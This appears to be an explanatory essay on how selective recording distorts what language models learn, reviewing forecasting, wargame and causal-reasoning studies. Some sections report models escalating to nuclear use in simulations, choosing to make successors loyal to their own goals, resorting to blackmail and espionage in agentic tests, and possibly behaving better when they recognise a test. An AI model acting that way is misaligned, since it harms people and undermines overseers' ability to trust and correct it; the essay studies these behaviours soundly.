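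Incident reports are selective too. Suppose a company runs an AI agent 10,000 times and 100 of the runs fail. People write up half of the failures but only 0.1% of the uneventful runs. That makes 50 accounts of failures and about 10 of uneventful runs, so about 83% of the accounts describe a failure, although only 1% of the runs failed.

So far only the frequency of failures is wrong. A false correlation appears if journalists also care who made the agent. Suppose half of the runs use a famous company's agent, which fails as often as the others. If people write up 80% of its failures and 20% of the others', about 45 accounts cover the famous company's agent and 40 of them (89%) describe a failure. For the other agents, it is 10 of about 15 (67%).

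A report that counts every run gives readers the correct rate of 1%. But it is only one document, so a text predictor asked to describe a run might still write about a failure. The rate also applies only to the situations the researchers tested. If they chose situations where they expected failures, the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

### Prompts about the future

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) uses a camera as a metaphor for the whole process that turns events into training text. A model that predicts this text predicts what the camera will show. A prompt therefore establishes only that certain words appeared in front of the camera, not that they are true.

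Someone might prompt a model with the title of a scientific paper and the date 2045 to learn about future discoveries. The model has to infer how such a page might have come to exist. No page in its training data was written in 2045, so the pages with that date are fiction, forecasts or mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues observe that GPT-3.5 seemed to treat text about the future as fiction.

A better predictor might treat the date as real, which could be more dangerous. If AI systems write most scientific papers by 2045, the paper's most likely author is an AI. A model that predicts some of those systems will be malign might then write what a malign system would write, even though the user asked only for a paper. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest choosing prompts that make a human author more likely.

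Hubinger and colleagues' argument requires the model to predict that AI systems will be malign, but not to have harmful goals of its own. That prediction could come partly from fiction in which powerful AI nearly always goes wrong. The argument applies most clearly to pure text predictors, and they were unsure whether models are still best understood that way after post-training with human feedback.

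### Forecasts told as stories

Stories about future events can be checked after the events happen. Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, asked GPT-4 about the 2022 Academy Awards, which took place six months after its training data ended. They used one prompt to ask directly which nominee was most likely to win, and another to request a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter announces the winner. They ran each prompt 100 times.

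| Award | Correct when asked directly | Correct in a story |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor | 25% | 100% |
| Supporting actress | 35% | 99% |
| Actor | 19% | 97% |
| Actress | 13% | 42% |
| Picture | 2% | 18% |

Much of the difference arises because GPT-4 often didn't answer the direct question. For best actor, it named a single person in only 26 of the 100 direct answers, and 19 of those were right (73%). The story had to include a winner, so GPT-4 nearly always named one. Among answers that named someone, those in stories were still right more often, but 100 answers about one award amount to a single forecast repeated, and there were only five awards.

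When Pham and Cunningham asked for monthly inflation figures, a scene with the head of the US central bank gave more realistic numbers than one with an unnamed economics professor. Adding the fact that Russia had invaded Ukraine made the central banker's figures less accurate.

Direct questions worked better than stories in a larger and newer test. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested 12 models on 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and gave them the same news articles with both kinds of prompt. The story prompt asked for a script in which two famous forecasters talk on the day the answer becomes known. Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the story. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better and always answering 50% gives 0.25.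 OpenAI's o3 had the best direct score, 0.135, but scored 0.199 with the story.

Lu had to state firmly in the prompt that the two forecasters are never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote scenes in which the forecasters sighed over a failed prediction. A mistake makes a better scene than a correct forecast, so this is a small example of selection in fiction.

The instruction may have caused a different problem, overconfidence, because characters who are never wrong tend to sound certain. Suppose a model can pick the right outcome 80% of the time. If it gives its pick a probability of 80%, its Brier score is 0.16. If it gives 95%, its score worsens to 0.18. The story could therefore make the model's probabilities less accurate without changing which outcome it expects. This would also help reconcile the two studies, since overconfidence does no harm when the task is only to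 name a winner.

### Simulated wars

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), language models controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear attacks. The researchers told them their actions would have real consequences and didn't say it was a simulation. All five models escalated early on, even when the simulation began without a conflict, and none de-escalated significantly later.

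Rivera and colleagues suggest that scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that the models learned from this imbalance. This would resemble the selection in incident reports, since people rarely write books about crises that end quietly. They didn't test this explanation. They also described some of the simulated nations as wanting to change the world order, which gave the models another reason to escalate.

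GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without post-training, chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, while GPT-4 never did. Choosing at random would also give about 7% if two of the 27 actions were nuclear, so the result may not show that the base model had learned to continue war stories. The base model also didn't receive the list of past actions that the other models got, because it could handle only shorter prompts.

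In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), newer models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

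The simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. The counts of nuclear use include these accidents. For example, GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a milder action. Accidents can't explain why the models never made a concession.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A countdown is a familiar plot device, so the deadline may have made the game read more like a thriller. A deadline is also a good reason to act, because a side that is losing on the last turn gains nothing by waiting. Payne notes that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the games can't isolate the effect of the deadline.

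The instructions may explain some of the escalation. One scenario included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". Claude cited this line and its assigned role as the aggressor when it threatened a strategic nuclear attack. A model that had never seen a war story might do the same if it took the instructions seriously.

Payne suggests that the models may have learned from Cold War writing that treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable. He also warns that the human record may make the taboo against nuclear weapons look stronger than it is, because every crisis between great powers so far has ended without nuclear use. He calls this "survivorship bias", but that seems only partly right. An all-out war might have left nobody to write about it, but many people would have survived a limited strike and recorded it. The larger problem is that there have been few crises between great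 powers.

### Changing the training text about AI

The games can't show where a model's behavior came from, because nobody varied the training text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied it in *Alignment Pretraining* to test what Alex Turner has called "self-fulfilling misalignment", the idea that a model learns how an AI is supposed to behave from text about misbehaving AI. On this view, the words "You are an AI assistant" assign the model a role that it learned how to play from its training text. They also credit essays by nostalgebraist and janus as influences.

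The researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, small by current standards. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second and third were trained on the same text plus invented documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers filtered most text about AI out of the fourth model's data. The models then answered questions with two options, such as whether to make a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own goals. The researchers had written the invented documents to match some of these questions and held out the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option.

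| Training text | Matched questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Added text about harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |

Text about well-behaved AI had a large effect on the models' choices, even on questions the documents didn't cover. None of these documents recorded anything a real AI system had done, so the choices followed how the text portrayed AI rather than how real systems behave.

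There is less evidence that text about harmful AI makes models worse. The increase from 45% to 51% didn't carry over to the held-out questions. Both figures are close to the 50% that choosing at random would give, so the models trained on ordinary text and on added harmful text may often have been guessing. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, and a six-point difference could come from chance variation in training.

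Removing text about AI lowered the rate on both sets of questions, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI has some harmful influence. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as negative portrayals of intelligent machines, so the result doesn't show that fiction is the cause. To test whether it is, researchers could remove only the fiction, or keep the stories and rewrite their endings.

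Tice and colleagues then gave all four models identical post-training. When a prompt asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on ordinary text chose the harmful option 34% of the time on the matched questions, compared with 9% for the one trained with added text about well-behaved AI. Even the model trained with added text about harmful AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that post-training may correct bad behavior more easily if a model has already been trained on clear examples of it. But when they added the harmful text only near the end of training, they found increases in bad behavior that lasted through post-training.

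Adding favorable documents only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well after post-training as using them throughout (15% harmful choices compared with 13%, without the prompt about honesty), so developers could train an existing model on them. The added text lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

### Contrived tests and what could explain them

In 2025 Anthropic published tests of what it called agentic misalignment, in which models choose harmful actions on their own. According to passages reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), it gave models considerable freedom and obstructed their goals. Some models from every company whose models it tested resorted to actions such as blackmail or corporate espionage, and in extreme scenarios to actions that could lead to someone's death. Anthropic attributed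 this to strategic reasoning rather than confusion. It knew of no such cases in real use at the time.

One objection is that the details of such tests suggest a plot to the model. A blackmail test needs a threat, a secret and a way to use it, whereas most messages in a real employee's inbox lead to nothing. A test that includes little beyond the details it needs resembles a short story, and the model may produce the ending such a story usually has.

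Suppose a model's training data has 1,000 texts that begin with an AI facing shutdown and a chance to prevent it. In the 900 that are stories, the AI resists 80% of the time. In the 100 that are records of real operations, it resists 1% of the time. A model that imitated all 1,000 would resist 72% of the time. If a prompt had enough routine detail to make the text nine times as likely to be a record as a story, the same model would resist 9% of the time, though its predicted rate for real systems would still be 1%.

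This is a good reason not to treat the rate in a contrived test as the rate in ordinary use, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger. If a model has access to email, the blackmail message is sent whether or not the model is acting out a story. Real emergencies can also involve secrets, threats and deadlines, so they may prompt the model to follow the same plots.

Models may behave badly in tests for other reasons. They may be following instructions that emphasize a goal, or they may have acquired a goal in post-training that they pursue in any setting. They may also recognize the test, in which case they might play along with what the testers seem to want or behave better than usual because they expect scrutiny.

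Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one feature of a scenario at a time.

| Explanation | Change to the scenario or model | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Plot cues | Bury the same facts among routine ones | Fewer harmful actions |
| Instruction following | Remove the emphasis on the goal, or permit failure | Fewer harmful actions |
| Recognition of a test | Make the scenario more realistic, with the same facts and incentives | More or fewer harmful actions |
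| Goals from post-training | Use the model before post-training | Fewer harmful actions |

Some of these changes could affect a model's behavior for more than one reason. Routine details, for example, also make a scenario more realistic and can distract the model from the important facts. Researchers should therefore check that the model can still answer questions about the threat and the secret. They could also ask people to rate how much each version resembles a story and how much it resembles a test, then compare versions that differ on only one rating.

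The existing experiments provide only partial evidence. GPT-4-Base was more violent than GPT-4 in the simulated wars, so that comparison shows no sign that post-training caused the escalation. Newer models with other kinds of post-training may differ. The four models from Tice and colleagues had identical post-training, so the 25-point gap between two of them must come from earlier training. But their questions were short choices between two options, and the researchers didn't vary how dramatic the situations were.

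Researchers could give those four models a dramatic and a plain version of each question, with the same options and incentives. If models choose the harmful option more often in the dramatic versions because of what they learned from writing about AI, the difference should be smaller in the model trained without most of that writing. If the difference is just as large, the cause may be stories about people, which the filter left in, or something else about the dramatic wording.

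## Whether a predictor can tell a recording artifact from a cause

A model that has learned from novels that powerful AI systems usually go wrong can use that correlation to write convincing novels. The correlation becomes a problem when someone uses it to estimate how real systems behave or to decide what to do about them. The same is true of any correlation created by what people chose to write down.

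### Three uses of a correlation

In the invented record of 1,031 biographies, 85% of the unskilled people were well connected, compared with 10% of the skilled. In the population, 10% of each group was well connected. An estimate of 85% is therefore correct for unskilled people in the record but too high for unskilled people in the population.

| Use | Question | Answer based on the record | Right answer |
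|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | The next biography describes an unskilled person. Will it mention connections? | 85% likely | 85% likely |
| Estimating a population | What share of all unskilled people are well connected? | 85% | 10% |
| Choosing an action | If a skilled person lost her skill, what would her chance of being well connected be? | 85% | 10%, as before |

McMilin's models may likewise have been right to predict "he" more often in text about 1801, and they might still have given the correct number of girls born that year.

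Bad advice can appear to work when judged by the record. Suppose all 1,000 skilled people in the population read that the unskilled are better connected, and stop practicing until their skill is gone. Nobody gains a connection, so 100 of them are still well connected. Writers following the same rule as before now record 50 of those 100 and 9 of the other 900. The share of this group's biographies that mention connections rises from 10% to 85%, so a reader who compared the old biographies with the new ones would conclude that the advice had worked.

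A census that counted people by both traits would correct the population estimate, but it wouldn't always be enough for choosing an action. People who carry matches get lung cancer more often, but taking their matches away wouldn't lower their risk. Statisticians write P(Y given X) for how common Y is among people who have X, and P(Y given do(X)) for how common Y would be if everyone were given X. Selection can make P(Y given X) differ between the record and the population, and confounding can make P(Y given X) differ from P(Y given do(X)) even in a complete census.

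### What text can teach about causes

A model trained only on text does not run experiments, but many of the people who wrote the text did. Suppose an academy gave out its places by lottery and reported that 10% of the winners and 10% of the losers later became well connected. If the training made the winners more skilled, that result is better evidence about whether skill brings connections than all 1,031 biographies. Text also includes official statistics, textbook explanations of Berkson's paradox, and repair logs in which someone replaced a part and the fault went away.

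Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence when a model only reads about them. They trained a small model to imitate an expert program that worked with systems of five variables. The program changed each variable in turn to see what else changed, then used the results to maximize one chosen variable.

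In the training examples, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. In the test it did, and the best way to raise E was to change D or something that affected D. The model could now make its own changes to the system, and it still earned close to the highest possible reward. It needed to make those changes because observing the new system was not enough. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simple rules based on correlations.

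The same researchers tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no post-training, on a game in which one hidden feature (color, shape or texture) determined which object earned a reward. After seeing four worked examples in which only two of those features ever mattered, Chinchilla could discover that the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had picked the examples that worked best for the two familiar features, so an ordinary prompt might work less well.

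The small model learned from an expert's recorded actions and measurements, and Chinchilla learned from text, but both could then find causes by experimenting. That ability doesn't help much with questions about painters in 1850, since nobody can experiment on them. For those, a model depends on experiments and statistics that other people wrote up, which are also recorded selectively. If researchers run 100 trials of a useless drug, about 5 will seem to show an effect at the usual significance threshold. If journals publish all 5 and only 10 of the others, a third of the published trials will seem to show an effect.

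In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it still performs well when its environment changes. Their agent makes a decision, such as a diagnosis, and gets a score for it. The environment then changes. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain.

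Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent makes nearly the best decision after every change of this kind, to any relevant variable, then its decisions are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal graph. They mix different changes in varying proportions and find the point where the agent switches decisions. At that point both decisions must have the same expected score, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. The closer the agent's decisions are to the best ones, the more accurate the graph.

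The theorem states what success would require, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. Richens and Everitt say that an agent can't learn the causal model if its training data don't determine that model. They also say that selection bias is a kind of change that interventions don't naturally represent. Moving from the biographies to the whole population is a change of that kind, so the theorem doesn't show that a model that can handle interventions could also handle this move.

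### Repeated statements and mistaken evidence

A model can give a correct causal answer by repeating claims from its training data. Lampinen and colleagues quote an argument by Willig and colleagues that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". Thousands of pages state that smoking causes lung cancer, so a model can produce that claim just by predicting text, and the claim will be correct because the people who wrote the pages were right. Questions about well-known causes therefore can't show whether a model is doing more than repeating. The five-variable experiment is better evidence that some models can do more, because no training example contained an effect of D on E.

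Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe an error that can occur even when no episodes are missing from the record. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model that learns from many such episodes, but never sees what the expert was told, learns that the opened box always contains the prize, which is true when the expert chooses. When the model chooses, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the chance is one half.

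The model has used its own choice as evidence, as if someone who knew the answer had made it. Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's actions as interventions, which carry no information about what came before them. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so the probability of finding it is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. Making this correction in general requires knowing the causal structure. The error also disappears if the model has all the information the expert had.

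Something similar could happen in a chat. In medical text, a doctor who names a disease has usually examined the patient. A chatbot that names a disease without good grounds may then continue as if someone had examined the patient, and describe findings that support the diagnosis.

The error with the boxes is confounding, not collider bias, because the location of the prize affects both the expert's choice and what is in the opened box. The error still makes a good text predictor a bad guide to action. The expert in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment had no such inside knowledge. It learned how each system worked from changes that the model could later make itself, which is probably why imitating the expert was enough.

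### Inferring causes from correlations

Early language models did badly when researchers tested causal reasoning without familiar facts. For *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023), Jin, Liu and colleagues wrote a program that generated 207,972 questions. Each question lists which of two to six variables are correlated and which become independent once others are known, then makes a claim such as "A directly causes B". The claim is valid only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the list. For example, if A and B are independent but each is correlated with C, then C must be a common effect of A and B.

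None of the 17 models tested did much better than chance. Only 18.6% of the claims were valid, so a program that rejected every claim would have been right 81% of the time. Further training on the questions improved the models, but they failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) got better results from five models by taking them through a standard algorithm one step at a time. The algorithm links every pair of variables, removes the links between independent variables, and then works out the direction of the remaining links, starting with colliders. The improvement held when the researchers changed the variable names and the wording. The results show that models can follow this procedure when people supply it,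 but they don't show whether models would think of using it themselves.

Even a perfect score on Jin and colleagues' questions wouldn't show that a model can recognize a recording artifact, because the questions describe a closed system with no hidden variables. If a question stated that skill and connections were correlated and listed no other variables, the only possible conclusion would be that one causes the other. The question would exclude the real explanation, that both affect who gets a biography.

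### Reasoning about common effects

Psychologists call the pattern behind collider bias "explaining away." Once we know an effect occurred, learning that one cause was present makes the other less likely, as with the gene and smoking among heart patients.

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 students who had answered the same questions in an earlier study. In one set of questions, the reader imagines that big cities and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. Given a society with high mobility, the reader rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is to have low interest in religion. The rating should be lower if the society also has big cities. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus followed this pattern more strongly than the students did. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead treated one cause as evidence for the other.

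In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) extended the comparison to more than 20 models. With the effect present, they measured explaining away as the probability of one cause when the other was absent, minus its probability when the other was present. The students averaged about 0.1, and most models scored well above that. Most models also treated the two causes as independent when they had no information about the effect, which the students often failed to do. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, but asking them to reason step by step mostly restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same answers however the researchers changed the prompt.

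The right amount of explaining away depends on facts that the questions leave out, so a higher score isn't always better. Suppose each cause is present half the time. If each always produces the effect and nothing else does, the correct difference is 0.5. If each produces the effect only half the time and other things produce it in 30% of cases, the correct difference is about 0.12, close to the students' average. The models mostly treated the stated causes as the only ones that mattered. That is reasonable for a puzzle, but not for a written record, where many unmentioned things affect who gets recorded.

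These questions also specify which variables cause which, so a model that explains away correctly has calculated the effect of collider bias without having to identify a collider. The models named in the 2026 study date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may understate what current models can do.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests models that interpret road scenes and control vehicles, and some of its questions are about collider bias. The correct answer to these was often "No", so models that tended to answer "No" to everything scored well on them while getting many of the other questions wrong. Some of the strongest models overall did poorly on them. Another language model graded the written reasoning, and every model it graded was weakest at recognizing that a collider links its causes only when someone conditions on it. These grades depend on the grading model's reliability, but they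 agree with the pattern in the answers.

### Seeing causes where there are none

Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, tested three models on data that gave no reason to infer a cause. In one task, the models read records of 20 to 100 patients who recovered equally often with and without a drug, then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. In another, they read about a superstition, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck, along with stories from two believers that undermined it. They then rated how likely bad luck was, given a broken mirror. In a third, they wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about absurd correlations.

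| | Average rating of useless drugs | Drugs rated 0 | Average rating for superstitions | Headlines that implied a cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75 | 0% | 57 | 35.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43 | 12.1% | 27 | 17.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34 | 28.5% | 14 | 28.9% |

The drug ratings are weaker evidence against the models than they look, partly because zero was not always the best answer. Some of the drugs were real, such as paracetamol for fever, and a model has good reasons from outside the data to think they work. The samples were also small. If 4 of 10 treated patients and 4 of 10 untreated patients recover, the 95% interval for the drug's effect runs from about −43 to +43 percentage points. The models also had to answer with only a number, so they couldn't write out a count of the recoveries first.

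Still, none of this justifies an average of 75 on a scale where 50 means "quite effective". In a follow-up, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran each drug scenario ten times on the same three models, and GPT-4o mini again never answered 0. Ratings were no lower for invented drugs than for real ones, so knowledge of real drugs can't be the main explanation.

The superstition task is weaker evidence because its ratings don't separate coincidence from cause. People have bad luck whether or not they break mirrors, so the probability of bad luck after breaking one isn't zero. A model could give a rating of 14 without treating the broken mirror as a cause.

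The headline task mostly tests text prediction. An earlier study found that 22% of press releases written by people presented correlations as causes, so a model that imitated those releases perfectly would sometimes do the same. A causal headline therefore doesn't show that the model would call the claim true if asked.

Stories may encourage a similar habit. Carro and colleagues cite Joshi and colleagues, who trained models on artificial text and found that the models treated earlier events as causes of later ones. That guess is often right in a novel, but it is much less reliable in a hospital log or a diary, which records events in the order they happened.

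### Explaining Berkson's paradox and using it

A model can explain Berkson's paradox if its training text included a few good explanations. It is harder to notice, without a hint, that a correlation could come from how the cases were collected. People can miss this too, as when someone passes a statistics exam and then takes advice from a book that covers only successful investors.

To test this, researchers could show a model the counts for the 1,031 people in the invented record and ask what share of all unskilled people in the town were well connected. The question has to be about the town, because 85% is the correct share in the biographies. The prompt wouldn't mention bias, and its versions would differ only in the sentence that explains where the biographies came from.

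| What the prompt says about the source | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Editors included half of the people with either trait and 1% of the rest | 10% |
| Editors chose one resident in ten at random | About 85% |
| Nothing | The counts don't settle it |

In the first version, a model can divide 450 by 50% to get 900 unskilled people with connections, and 81 by 1% to get 8,100 without. The second version is meant to catch a model that warns about bias whatever the evidence, since that model would look perceptive on the first version alone. As with the populations that left identical records, the model can't work out which answer to give from the counts alone and has to use the sentence about the editors.

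Half of the prompts would include a hint, such as "Consider how these people came to be in the table." If a model answered correctly only with the hint, it could apply the idea but didn't unprompted. In a separate conversation, the researchers would ask it to define Berkson's paradox. They should also repeat the test with unfamiliar traits and settings, since a model might recognize textbook examples such as hospital patients or short basketball players.

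One could also test how a model chooses an action by asking it whether a skilled resident would become better connected if she lost her skill. With the selective editors, the counts are no evidence that she would. With the random sample, the correlation is real, but it could have a common cause. For example, rich families might provide connections and also spare their children from learning a trade. A model that describes the population correctly from the random sample could therefore still give bad advice.

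None of the studies above ran this test, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. The closest result comes from the headline task, in which some abstracts warned that correlation does not imply causation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's headlines claimed only a correlation for 85.7% of those abstracts and for 84.1% of abstracts with neither a warning nor causal language. GPT-4o mini implied a cause slightly more often for abstracts with the warning than for those with causal language.
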